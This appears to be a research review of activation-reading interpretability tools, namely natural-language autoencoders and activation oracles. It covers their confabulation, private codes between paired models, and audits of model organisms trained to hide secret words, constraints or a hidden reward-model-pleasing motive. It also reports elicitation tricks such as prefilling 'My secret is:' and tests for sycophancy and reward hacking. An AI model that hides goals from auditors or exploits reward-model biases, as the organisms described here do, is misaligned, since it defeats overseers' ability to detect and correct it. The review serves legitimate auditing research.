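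Training for reconstruction removed useless material. In separate runs, the experimenters had Claude end every summary by demanding the destruction of Carthage, or work a love of Carthage into the wording. The fixed sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, and the scattered references were almost gone by step 200. Fixed phrases take up space without giving any information about the activation. False statements that vary with the text can be informative, so training does not push the verbalizer to drop them.

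Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, even when told to get everything wrong, and the last word has a large effect on an activation. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true fragments may therefore account for much of the score. Either way, a verbalizer can score nearly as well as a normal one even when almost everything it writes about the text is wrong.

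### Why the studies disagree about training

| Work | Subject models | Judge | What counts against a description | Trend in normal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5, in the detailed analysis | Verifiably false claims about the text | Roughly flat |
| The warm-start experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | False or nonsensical claims, with partial credit | Plausible share falls from 21% to 7.6% |
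| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Contradicted or unsupported claims | Unsupported share rises |

The disagreement probably comes partly from different definitions. If a text contains no information about its writer, the guess that the writer is a retired teacher is unsupported but not verifiably false. A verbalizer that makes more of these guesses as training goes on would score worse with Lek and colleagues' judge, but not necessarily with Anthropic's. In the warm-start experiment, nonsensical claims also scored zero. Writing quality falls during NLA training, so some of the drop from 21% to 7.6% may come from claims becoming garbled.

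The subject models also differ, since Anthropic's flat rate comes from Claude models and the worsening results come from open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Training details matter too. With the same judge and subject model, Lek and colleagues found 92.6% of claims unsupported in Anthropic's released Qwen NLA and 83.7% in their own rerun of the recipe, which used warm-start summaries written by another model. Applying all three judges to the same explanations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging, but nobody has done this.

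Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and confabulation for their three models. However, the confabulation measure in those correlations averages the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, which grew a good deal during training. The share of unsupported claims, and the share of the text they occupied, rose by at most 11 percentage points. That rise still counts against the argument that reconstruction weeds out falsehoods, and so does Anthropic's flat rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they might have expected the rate to fall, since true claims matter more for reconstruction.

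### True information that earns no reward

True information in an explanation can also have no effect on the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues show this with activations that consist of two numbers and take one of four equally likely values: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, or right, left, up and down. If the real activation is "right", the explanation "it is horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

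The reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1. The target also has length 1, so the squared error is $2(1-\cos)$, which is 0 if the output points in the target's direction, 2 if it is at right angles to it, and 4 if it points the opposite way. If the explanation is "horizontal", the target is equally likely to be right or left. Answering "right" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so 2 on average. Answering "up" always gives 2. Every other answer also averages 2, because the two possible targets are opposite and average to zero. The average is also 2 without any explanation, so "horizontal" does not reduce the error, even though it is true and useful.

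An explanation that narrows the activation to right or up also rules out half of the possibilities, but the two remaining targets do not cancel. The reconstructor can output the direction halfway between them, about $(0.71, 0.71)$, for an average error of about 0.59. In general, the best achievable error depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second input, which is the real activation with random noise added:

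$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the amounts of signal and noise. The reconstructor has to predict the noise from this blurred copy and the explanation.

In the worked case, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the blurred activation, scaled back up, is $(0.55, 0.5)$, about as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the best estimate of the original is a compromise near $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of about 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the estimate to about $(0.91, 0)$ and reduces the error to about 0.008, so the explanation now earns a reward. Over all the noise levels used in training, the advantage averages about $\log 2$, or one bit, as expected from ruling out half of the possibilities.

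The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstruction errors at noise levels from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. The cleanest levels contribute little because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the explanation. The noisiest levels also contribute little because nearly pure noise leaves the reconstructor in the same position as before. Lek and colleagues kept the usual warm start for the verbalizer and the penalty for drifting from it.

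| Subject model | Unsupported claims, normal NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, normal NLA | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy at judging properties of the source text and picking its continuation stayed within about a point of the normal NLA's. Scores for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were two points higher for Gemma and four points lower for Apertus.

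Flow-NLA reduced confabulation in every case, but more than 60% of claims remained unsupported, and it isn't clear why the method helps. The new reward still depends on predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can reward unsupported wording. The four-direction example explains why true information can go unrewarded, but not why false claims become less common. In real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, the possibilities an explanation leaves open will rarely cancel exactly, so nobody knows how much information normal training ignores. Lek and colleagues also changed how they warm-start and average the reconstructor, and they caution that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can attribute to the reward alone.

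### False details that carry information

Dingeto found a worse outcome in an artificial setting, where the reconstruction depended on false details. The subject models were small transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story named a person, a place and an object before the point where the NLA read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. Because every story came from a template, Dingeto knew which claims were true and which facts the activation could not contain.

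In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described Mia at a market with a mirror, and added that Mia went on to paint and found a shell. The description's reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Changing "paint" lowered it by 0.14, even though the story's activity came after the point where the activation was read, so the activation could not have contained it. Changing "Mia", the only true detail mentioned here, lowered it by 0.01.

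The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use "market", "mirror" and "paint" as signals for something else. Dingeto calls these private codes and found them in all five standard training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered.

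Denamganaï found that paraphrasing an explanation typically worsened the released Qwen NLA's reconstruction only about 2% as much as substituting another activation's explanation, and took this as evidence against private conventions between its two models. But codes like Dingeto's would survive a paraphrase, as would the white jacket if it stands for amateur writing. There is no direct evidence that released NLAs use such codes, which probably develop more easily in a toy world with a few dozen possible words.

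### Rewarding truth directly

The simplest remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a language-model judge to the last 50 steps of training an NLA for Qwen3-8B. The judge rewarded claims that the surrounding text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The only clear loss on their other tests was that the NLA less often mentioned concepts that they had injected into the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. This was predictable, because a vague claim such as "the model is processing text" is always true and so satisfies the judge. The judge checks claims only against the input, so this training does not directly improve the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning.

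Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but an audit of individual claims showed no improvement. Using another model to pick the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

Šekrst and Geld instead propose changing how NLA output is reported. They would put the part of an explanation that identifies an activation and the part that describes its role in separate fields, and label the second a hypothesis until somebody tests it by intervening on the model. They would also publish the confabulation rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for uncheckable ones. These changes are sensible for readers, but the minimum estimate assumes that verbalizers are at least as unreliable about the model's reasoning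 as about the text, which is plausible but not established.

### Training the subject model to be readable

Since the missing details are often absent from the activation, Dingeto's main remedy is to change the subject model. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, or heads, that read one of the model's layers during training. Each head must predict something the researcher has chosen in advance, such as which of 64 common words appeared recently. The model minimises

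$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the normal loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the heads' prediction error, and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can read. The targets have to come from outside the model. When Dingeto instead trained a model to bring its activations closer to the NLA's reconstructions, it lost information that a probe had previously been able to read.

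In the story world this worked almost perfectly. New probes recovered the name, place and object every time, the model's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001, and new verbalizers nearly always stated all three facts correctly. The private codes disappeared. The verbalizers still invented what happened after the reading point, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those inventions.

Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes could tell whether a word had appeared with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The cost in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words it was clearly larger, at 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

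The benefit to the verbalizer was smaller. About 44% of the words it named were correct, up from 6% for a verbalizer trained on the unmodified model. A probe on the same activations was correct about 80% of the time when it recovered as many words. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap. The probe is therefore the better tool for detecting content chosen in advance, but it cannot detect anything else.

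When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, but using the heads on every tenth step kept most of it. An auditor can't apply RECAP to a finished model without training it further, which changes the model under audit. RECAP also covers only content that somebody thought to list.

Even where RECAP works, it guarantees only that the activation contains the information. When Dingeto replaced the activation at that layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so the model may make almost no use of the chosen content even when it can be read from the activation.

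## Tests on secrets and fine-tuned behaviours absent from training

In the shuffled version of PersonaQA, the answer is in the subject model's weights but not in the input text, so recovering the text doesn't help the decoder. Researchers use the same design to test whether interpreters can find hidden traits. They train a trait into a model, called a model organism, so they know the correct answer.

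This set-up also resembles the job people want interpreters to do. A model with a hidden goal may deny having it, and an auditor can't expect the prompt to mention the goal.

Tests on model organisms can be too hard if the subject model doesn't use its secret while processing the prompt, which may be the case for PersonaQA. They can also be too easy if fine-tuning has pushed every activation towards the secret, because a crude tool will then find it.

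### Three models that keep a secret

Most later tests use organisms that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. There are three kinds:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and never write it. The word doesn't appear in their 300 training conversations either, so a model has to work it out from the hints. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced this game.
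- The user-gender models learned from 500 questions on subjects such as health, with answers that always assumed the same gender. They deny knowing the user's gender when asked.
- The side-constraint model receives an ordinary request plus a second instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits). It follows both and won't reveal the encoded one.

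The Taboo and gender models are versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the side-constraint model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Cywiński and colleagues checked that each model had learned its secret. For example, they asked the Taboo models for hints about any word, to see whether the hints would be about the secret one. All three kinds of model did about as well on these checks as ordinary models given the secret in their prompts.

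Fine-tuning on a few hundred narrow examples can leave an artificial trace of the secret in the model's activations on any input. Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples for the Taboo and gender models. They had not done this in an earlier draft, and they say the omission made white-box methods (those that use a model's internals) "unrealistically effective" on Taboo.

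The researchers then had a small language model guess each secret from one conversation and the output of one tool. Black-box methods, which use only the inputs and outputs of the model with the secret, worked best. When the researchers began that model's answer with words like "My secret is:", the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the side constraint. This worked less well on Taboo because fine-tuning strongly suppresses the secret word in English, though asking for it in another language helped. White-box tools such as the logit lens and SAEs helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a Taboo model can refuse a direct demand without representing its secret word in its activations, which leaves these tools nothing to find.

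### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on all three kinds of organism, including 20 Taboo models. During training, the oracles never received activations from a fine-tuned model. In the Taboo test, the subject model processed a message such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The oracle received the resulting activations and had to answer the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

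The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method. On the side constraint, it scored 59% and the best white-box method scored 52%. On gender, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched or beat the best black-box method on Taboo and gender, but did clearly worse on the side constraint.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and reported the result for the better one, which they chose on separate validation prompts. Cywiński and colleagues had also tuned their own methods on separate validation prompts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a question this way, and the questions also tell the oracle what kind of secret to look for.

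The baseline scores come from Cywiński and colleagues, who passed their tools' output to a small model that made the guess. The oracle answered directly, so part of its lead may exist because that model was weak. On the side-constraint task, GPT-4.1 also trimmed the oracle's answers to the expected format.

The side constraint is also a less clean test than the other two. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but the encoded instruction is in the prompt, and Llama could already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning. An oracle built from the same Llama could in principle recover the encoded string and decode it itself.

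Much of this ability doesn't depend on the broad training mixture. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data was within the margin of error of the best white-box method on all three tasks. It was less stable, though, scoring 91% on gender with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

### Facts about invented people

The oracles did worse on the shuffled PersonaQA. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a given food or country, so always giving one popular answer would score about 3 to 5%. The oracles therefore recover only a little information.

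Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35%, and broader training made no measurable difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the facts differently or that the gap comes from how they trained its oracle.

It is unclear what the best possible score would be. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may therefore not be firmly represented in the activations. Strangely, the oracles for Llama and Qwen beat the subject models on the yes-or-no questions.

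### Finding out what a model was fine-tuned on

In a more open-ended test, the auditor has to find out what a model was fine-tuned to do. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The oracle's input was the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on an unrelated request for a joke. An agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, which another model graded from 1 to 5.

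The oracle-equipped agent averaged about 2, meaning it identified the general topic, such as medicine. The activation difference lens, which applies untrained patching and steering to the same differences, scored about the same. The oracle was more convenient because it needed only one fixed question, whereas the lens needed about 100 trial generations to set its steering strength.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the maximum because higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the model, and only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own subject, in 18% of its answers. This is only partly convincing, because the models still gave harmful advice within their own subjects. The agent could question them, so it could have noticed that the medical advice was bad.

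Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same kind of test with NLAs. The activation difference lens did better on average than both the oracles and the NLAs. The NLAs scored within half a grade of the oracles on average, and higher than them on the model trained on bad medical advice.

Another test applied NLAs to Taboo models and measured how often an explanation contained the secret word. For most words, the NLA mentioned the word mainly when reading the model that had been trained on it. But it mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for every model, so its high hit rates on those two words are weak evidence that it detected the secret. Tests of this kind need to check how often the NLA mentions each word when reading models that weren't trained on it.

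### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set the harder problem of finding the single motive behind dozens of odd behaviours. They used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Its training included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from higher scores for recipes with chocolate to lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

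The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the published work on this organism. It could talk to the audited model and, depending on the condition, read NLA explanations, inspect SAE features or search the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the auditor's final report, counting it as a success only if it established that the audited model knew its behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models.

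According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA across the reply, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. These mentions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. SAE features revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive they shared.

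| Training data the agent could search | Result of adding an NLA |
| --- | --- |
| None | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only, which includes the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone works well |
| All of it | Wins rise |

Agents that could search everything did worse than agents limited to the pretraining data. The agents with full access seemed to assume the problem came from the later stages of training and mainly searched there, so they missed the Oxford documents.

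The NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but they helped an agent explain a behaviour it had already noticed.

Success depended on which layer the NLA read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on this organism had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned specific biases but never reward models. They used that two-thirds depth for their main Claude NLAs, so an auditor who didn't know about the bias feature could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

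The grading also helped the NLA agents somewhat. The researchers extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old one undervalued it. They tuned the new rubric against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then left it unchanged.

The NLA's training text contained nothing about the Oxford paper, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained knowledge of the paper. An explanation that mentions Oxford could therefore come from those weights rather than from the activation being explained. The auditor would still learn something true about the organism, though not necessarily about that activation.

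A win rate of 15% per attempt may still be useful, because pooling findings across attempts might raise it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an earlier agent with a different design won the same game 13% of the time, and 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many runs. The win rates are not directly comparable, because the two projects used different auditor models and the earlier agent's successes depended on access to the training data.

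### How much depends on the organism

An oracle can be very good at detecting a constant shift in a model's activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the shift even at a strength where the generated text was almost unchanged and a language model reading the text did not detect it. Jakkli et al. suggest that narrow fine-tuning may add a similar constant vector, which would explain why oracles do well on model organisms. The added chat data is meant to prevent this, but nobody knows how completely it does.

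*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how readable an organism is also depends strongly on its training method. It tested models with about a billion parameters, using an investigator that wasn't told what to look for and saw only the oracle's descriptions of activation differences. *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeats this pipeline with and without the differences, and reports each tool's best score over several layers. This favours the tools, since a real auditor wouldn't know which layer gave the best answer.

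Few tests cover behaviours that training produced by accident. One involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations also named the language early when the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. Although this is only one case, it is good evidence of practical value, because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers could check the explanation against the data.

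*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives results for a newer oracle, trained on a 2026 data mix by Choi and colleagues. Its mean AUC was 0.85 over five tests, which included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at 0.83 and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) at 0.81. The activations came from transcripts that may show the behaviour, so an oracle could reach such scores partly by recovering the text.

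### Oracles on ordinary models

Jakkli and colleagues avoided model organisms and applied the released Qwen3 oracles to ordinary models, mostly while they were reasoning through problems. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracles' answers vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which applies to almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often false. When the subject model was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

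They then designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text would not help:

- **Predicting a number.** The subject model received an arithmetic problem and had to answer immediately. The oracle had to name the answer before the model wrote it. It kept giving the same numbers, such as 10 and 12, even for 1+1.
- **Detecting sycophancy.** Adding a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the subject model's answer, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to tell these cases from ones without a hint. It reached an AUC of 0.60 with activations from the full reply and about 0.55 in general. A probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.
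- **Noticing missing information.** The subject model worked on puzzles that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations from neutral phrases like "That means we only need to".

For the missing-information task, Jakkli and colleagues also forced the model to write the same words after a complete and an incomplete puzzle, so only its internal state could differ.

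| Puzzle | Words the model processed | Oracle reports missing information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Its own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | Its own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning copied from the complete case | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact. This strongly suggests that it relied on the words, though the result would be the same if activations at such neutral phrases contained little information about the puzzle.

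The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to change its mind. About 10% of answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after Jakkli and colleagues removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake, without changing the words at the reading point. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before that point.

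The oracle could also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Qwen censors, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one given them, which suggests that oracle training had weakened the censorship. The later workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations.

### Replies to the critique

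*Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that the poor sycophancy result is mostly due to a bad decision threshold. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is close to chance, but they still tend to give "Yes" a higher probability when it is the correct answer. On a similar sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, because their low scores were already AUCs. The two results would be consistent if Jakkli and colleagues had calculated AUC from the oracle's written answers rather than its probabilities. The tests may also differ in difficulty.

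The paper's other objection is that a single activation is often not enough. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The subject model scored lower than 2.10 when it was asked the same question with the full text.

The researchers also retrained the oracle. The most effective change was to replace the LatentQA questions with questions about the subject model's later reasoning, written so that they could rarely be answered from the preceding text alone. Together with smaller changes, this raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Answers became more specific and less often false, but the researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal. Oracles trained narrowly on particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

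Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording of the question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. For instance, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results. They think their narrow training data made this worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a more specific failure, in which an oracle trained on top of a Taboo model rarely recovers that model's own word.

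### Which answers to trust

An oracle that is right 21% of the time could still be useful if the auditor knew which answers were right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tests this on the Taboo task with four oracles. Two came from Karvonen and colleagues, and the other two read the activations of 27-billion-parameter models. The researchers trained 40 new Taboo organisms for these larger models. Each method had 6,000 attempts per oracle.

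The researchers compared several ways to get a confidence score from the oracle. It could write a number from 0 to 100 after its answer. It could answer 20 times, with the share of answers that matched the most common one used as its confidence. Or the researchers could give it the 20 possible secret words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them, which they call forced choice.

The table shows accuracy for free answers and forced choice. The other columns show the confidence score's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

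| Subject model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement over 20 answers | AUC, forced choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were uninformative. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", the scores became informative on all four oracles, so the oracles did have some information about their own reliability.

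Forced choice from a fixed list more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. Most wrong free answers were blank or generic words such as "secret" or "password". The list excludes these answers, which can otherwise take probability away from the right word. So an oracle often has more information about the secret than its written answer shows. For every oracle, at least nine in ten of the most confident half of forced-choice answers were right.

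An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Repeated sampling still works, but filtering by agreement discards many correct answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the oracle's Taboo accuracy was 46.6%. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but it left only 19.4% of cases and discarded roughly three in five of the correct answers.

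An auditor also can't treat agreement as the probability that an answer is correct. At the standard sampling temperature, agreement differed from actual accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. Five Taboo models with known words were enough to choose a better temperature, but choosing it this way requires examples of the kind of secret the auditor is looking for.

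The best layer also varied between models. In a separate test across layers, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. For Gemma-2-9B, the best depth was one quarter. Accuracy also differed by a factor of about ten between secret words, so an oracle's average accuracy is a poor guide to its chance of finding any particular secret.

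## Starting the interpreter from the subject model or from a different one

An activation decoder starts as a copy of an existing language model, so it has that model's knowledge and tendencies before it is trained to read activations. Pan et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. started from the subject model itself. When the subject is a fine-tuned version of another model, the decoder can start from that parent, as Karvonen et al. did with the oracles that read the Taboo models. The decoder can also start from an unrelated model, such as the small Microsoft model that Costarelli et al. trained to read Llama.

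When the interpreter starts as a copy of the subject model, a given direction in activation space probably means the same thing in both. An unrelated model can't use the subject's activations until they are translated. A copy may also be able to predict the subject's behavior, because it would behave the same way. But a copy has nearly all of the subject's knowledge, so a correct answer may come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. If the subject conceals something, the copy may conceal it too.

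### Models that explain themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument for starting the interpreter from a copy of the subject model. (Belinda Li led this study, and Millicent Li led the one that introduced PersonaQA.) Its "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The hypothesis only compares models' accuracy, so it could be true even if a reader could work out every explanation from the input text.

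In the first experiment, the subject model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each interpreter learned to take the direction of an SAE feature as input and write the feature's existing label, a short description of the text that activates it. Belinda Li and colleagues then tested the interpreters on new features, whole activations, and differences between the activations on paired texts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

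For SAE features, a language model compared each description with the existing label. Whole activations and differences have no labels, so another model used the description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. For these, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores are out of 100.

| Interpreter | New SAE features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
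| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject's own copy | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| No interpreter: label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The interpreter that started as a copy of the subject model beat those that started from Qwen and the much larger Llama, but one that started from Llama-3-8B, a different model from the subject, did as well as the copy. Interpreters also did better the more their activations resembled the subject's. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, and the subject seems to have no special advantage in decoding its own activations on this task.

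The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its vectors have a different number of dimensions from the subject's, so it needs a linear map to convert the subject's activations. When Belinda Li and colleagues first trained this map on ordinary web text to turn the subject's activations into the larger model's own, the score on whole activations rose 2.7-fold, but it was still lower than the score from looking up the most similar training feature.

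A copy of the subject model also needs fewer training examples, which matters when labels are expensive. Trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), it reached 71% of its final score from the judge, compared with 35% for Qwen.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Belinda Li and colleagues then used Qwen3-8B as the subject and trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of two experiments on it. In the first, activation patching, the subject processed "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The interpreter had to predict whether the subject's answer would change, and to what. In the second, the subject answered a multiple-choice question with an added line such as "Hint: B", and the interpreter had to predict the effect of removing the hint.

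| Interpreter for Qwen3-8B | Patching, fully correct | Hint removal, fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Llama explained Llama's features better than Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour better than Llama did, so the results can't simply reflect one model being the better interpreter.

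The 25-point gap on hints is especially informative because the interpreter received only text in that experiment, so Llama did not have to translate another model's activations. The Qwen copy probably did better because it would answer the question the same way as the subject and be influenced by the same hints. It still had to learn to report this, since the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, when about half of the answers did change.

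This is a real reason to use a copy, but the copy's predictions rely on its resemblance to the subject model, so they work only while the two behave alike. Training changes the copy while the subject stays fixed, and Belinda Li and colleagues acknowledge that using such a copy is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage without using activations. It replaced a model's written explanation of its own answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger.

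### Reading another model's activations

Early experiments on decoding another model family's activations gave discouraging results. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations and tested it on the six fact questions, about currencies, sports and so on. Its average accuracy was about 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a Llama decoder. Patching Llama's activations into an untrained Ministral through a fitted linear map did equally badly. Li and colleagues concluded that explaining one family's activations with another's model needs more work.

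*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that a decoder built from a different model can read the subject model's activations quite well if it has a good adapter. The adapter is a separate small network that turns one activation into a series of vectors the decoder can process like words. It is first trained alone, with the decoder frozen, to make the decoder reproduce the text that led to the activation. Then the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder are trained together to answer questions about the text.

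With Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, a decoder built on the same model scored 0.379 for how closely its answers matched the reference answers in meaning, and one built on Qwen3-4B scored 0.369. Larger decoders built on other models did better, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reached 0.388, slightly above the Llama decoder. In Belinda Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did poorly. Here the questions were about the text, so general language ability probably mattered more, and the adapter was much larger than a linear map, with about 241 million parameters.

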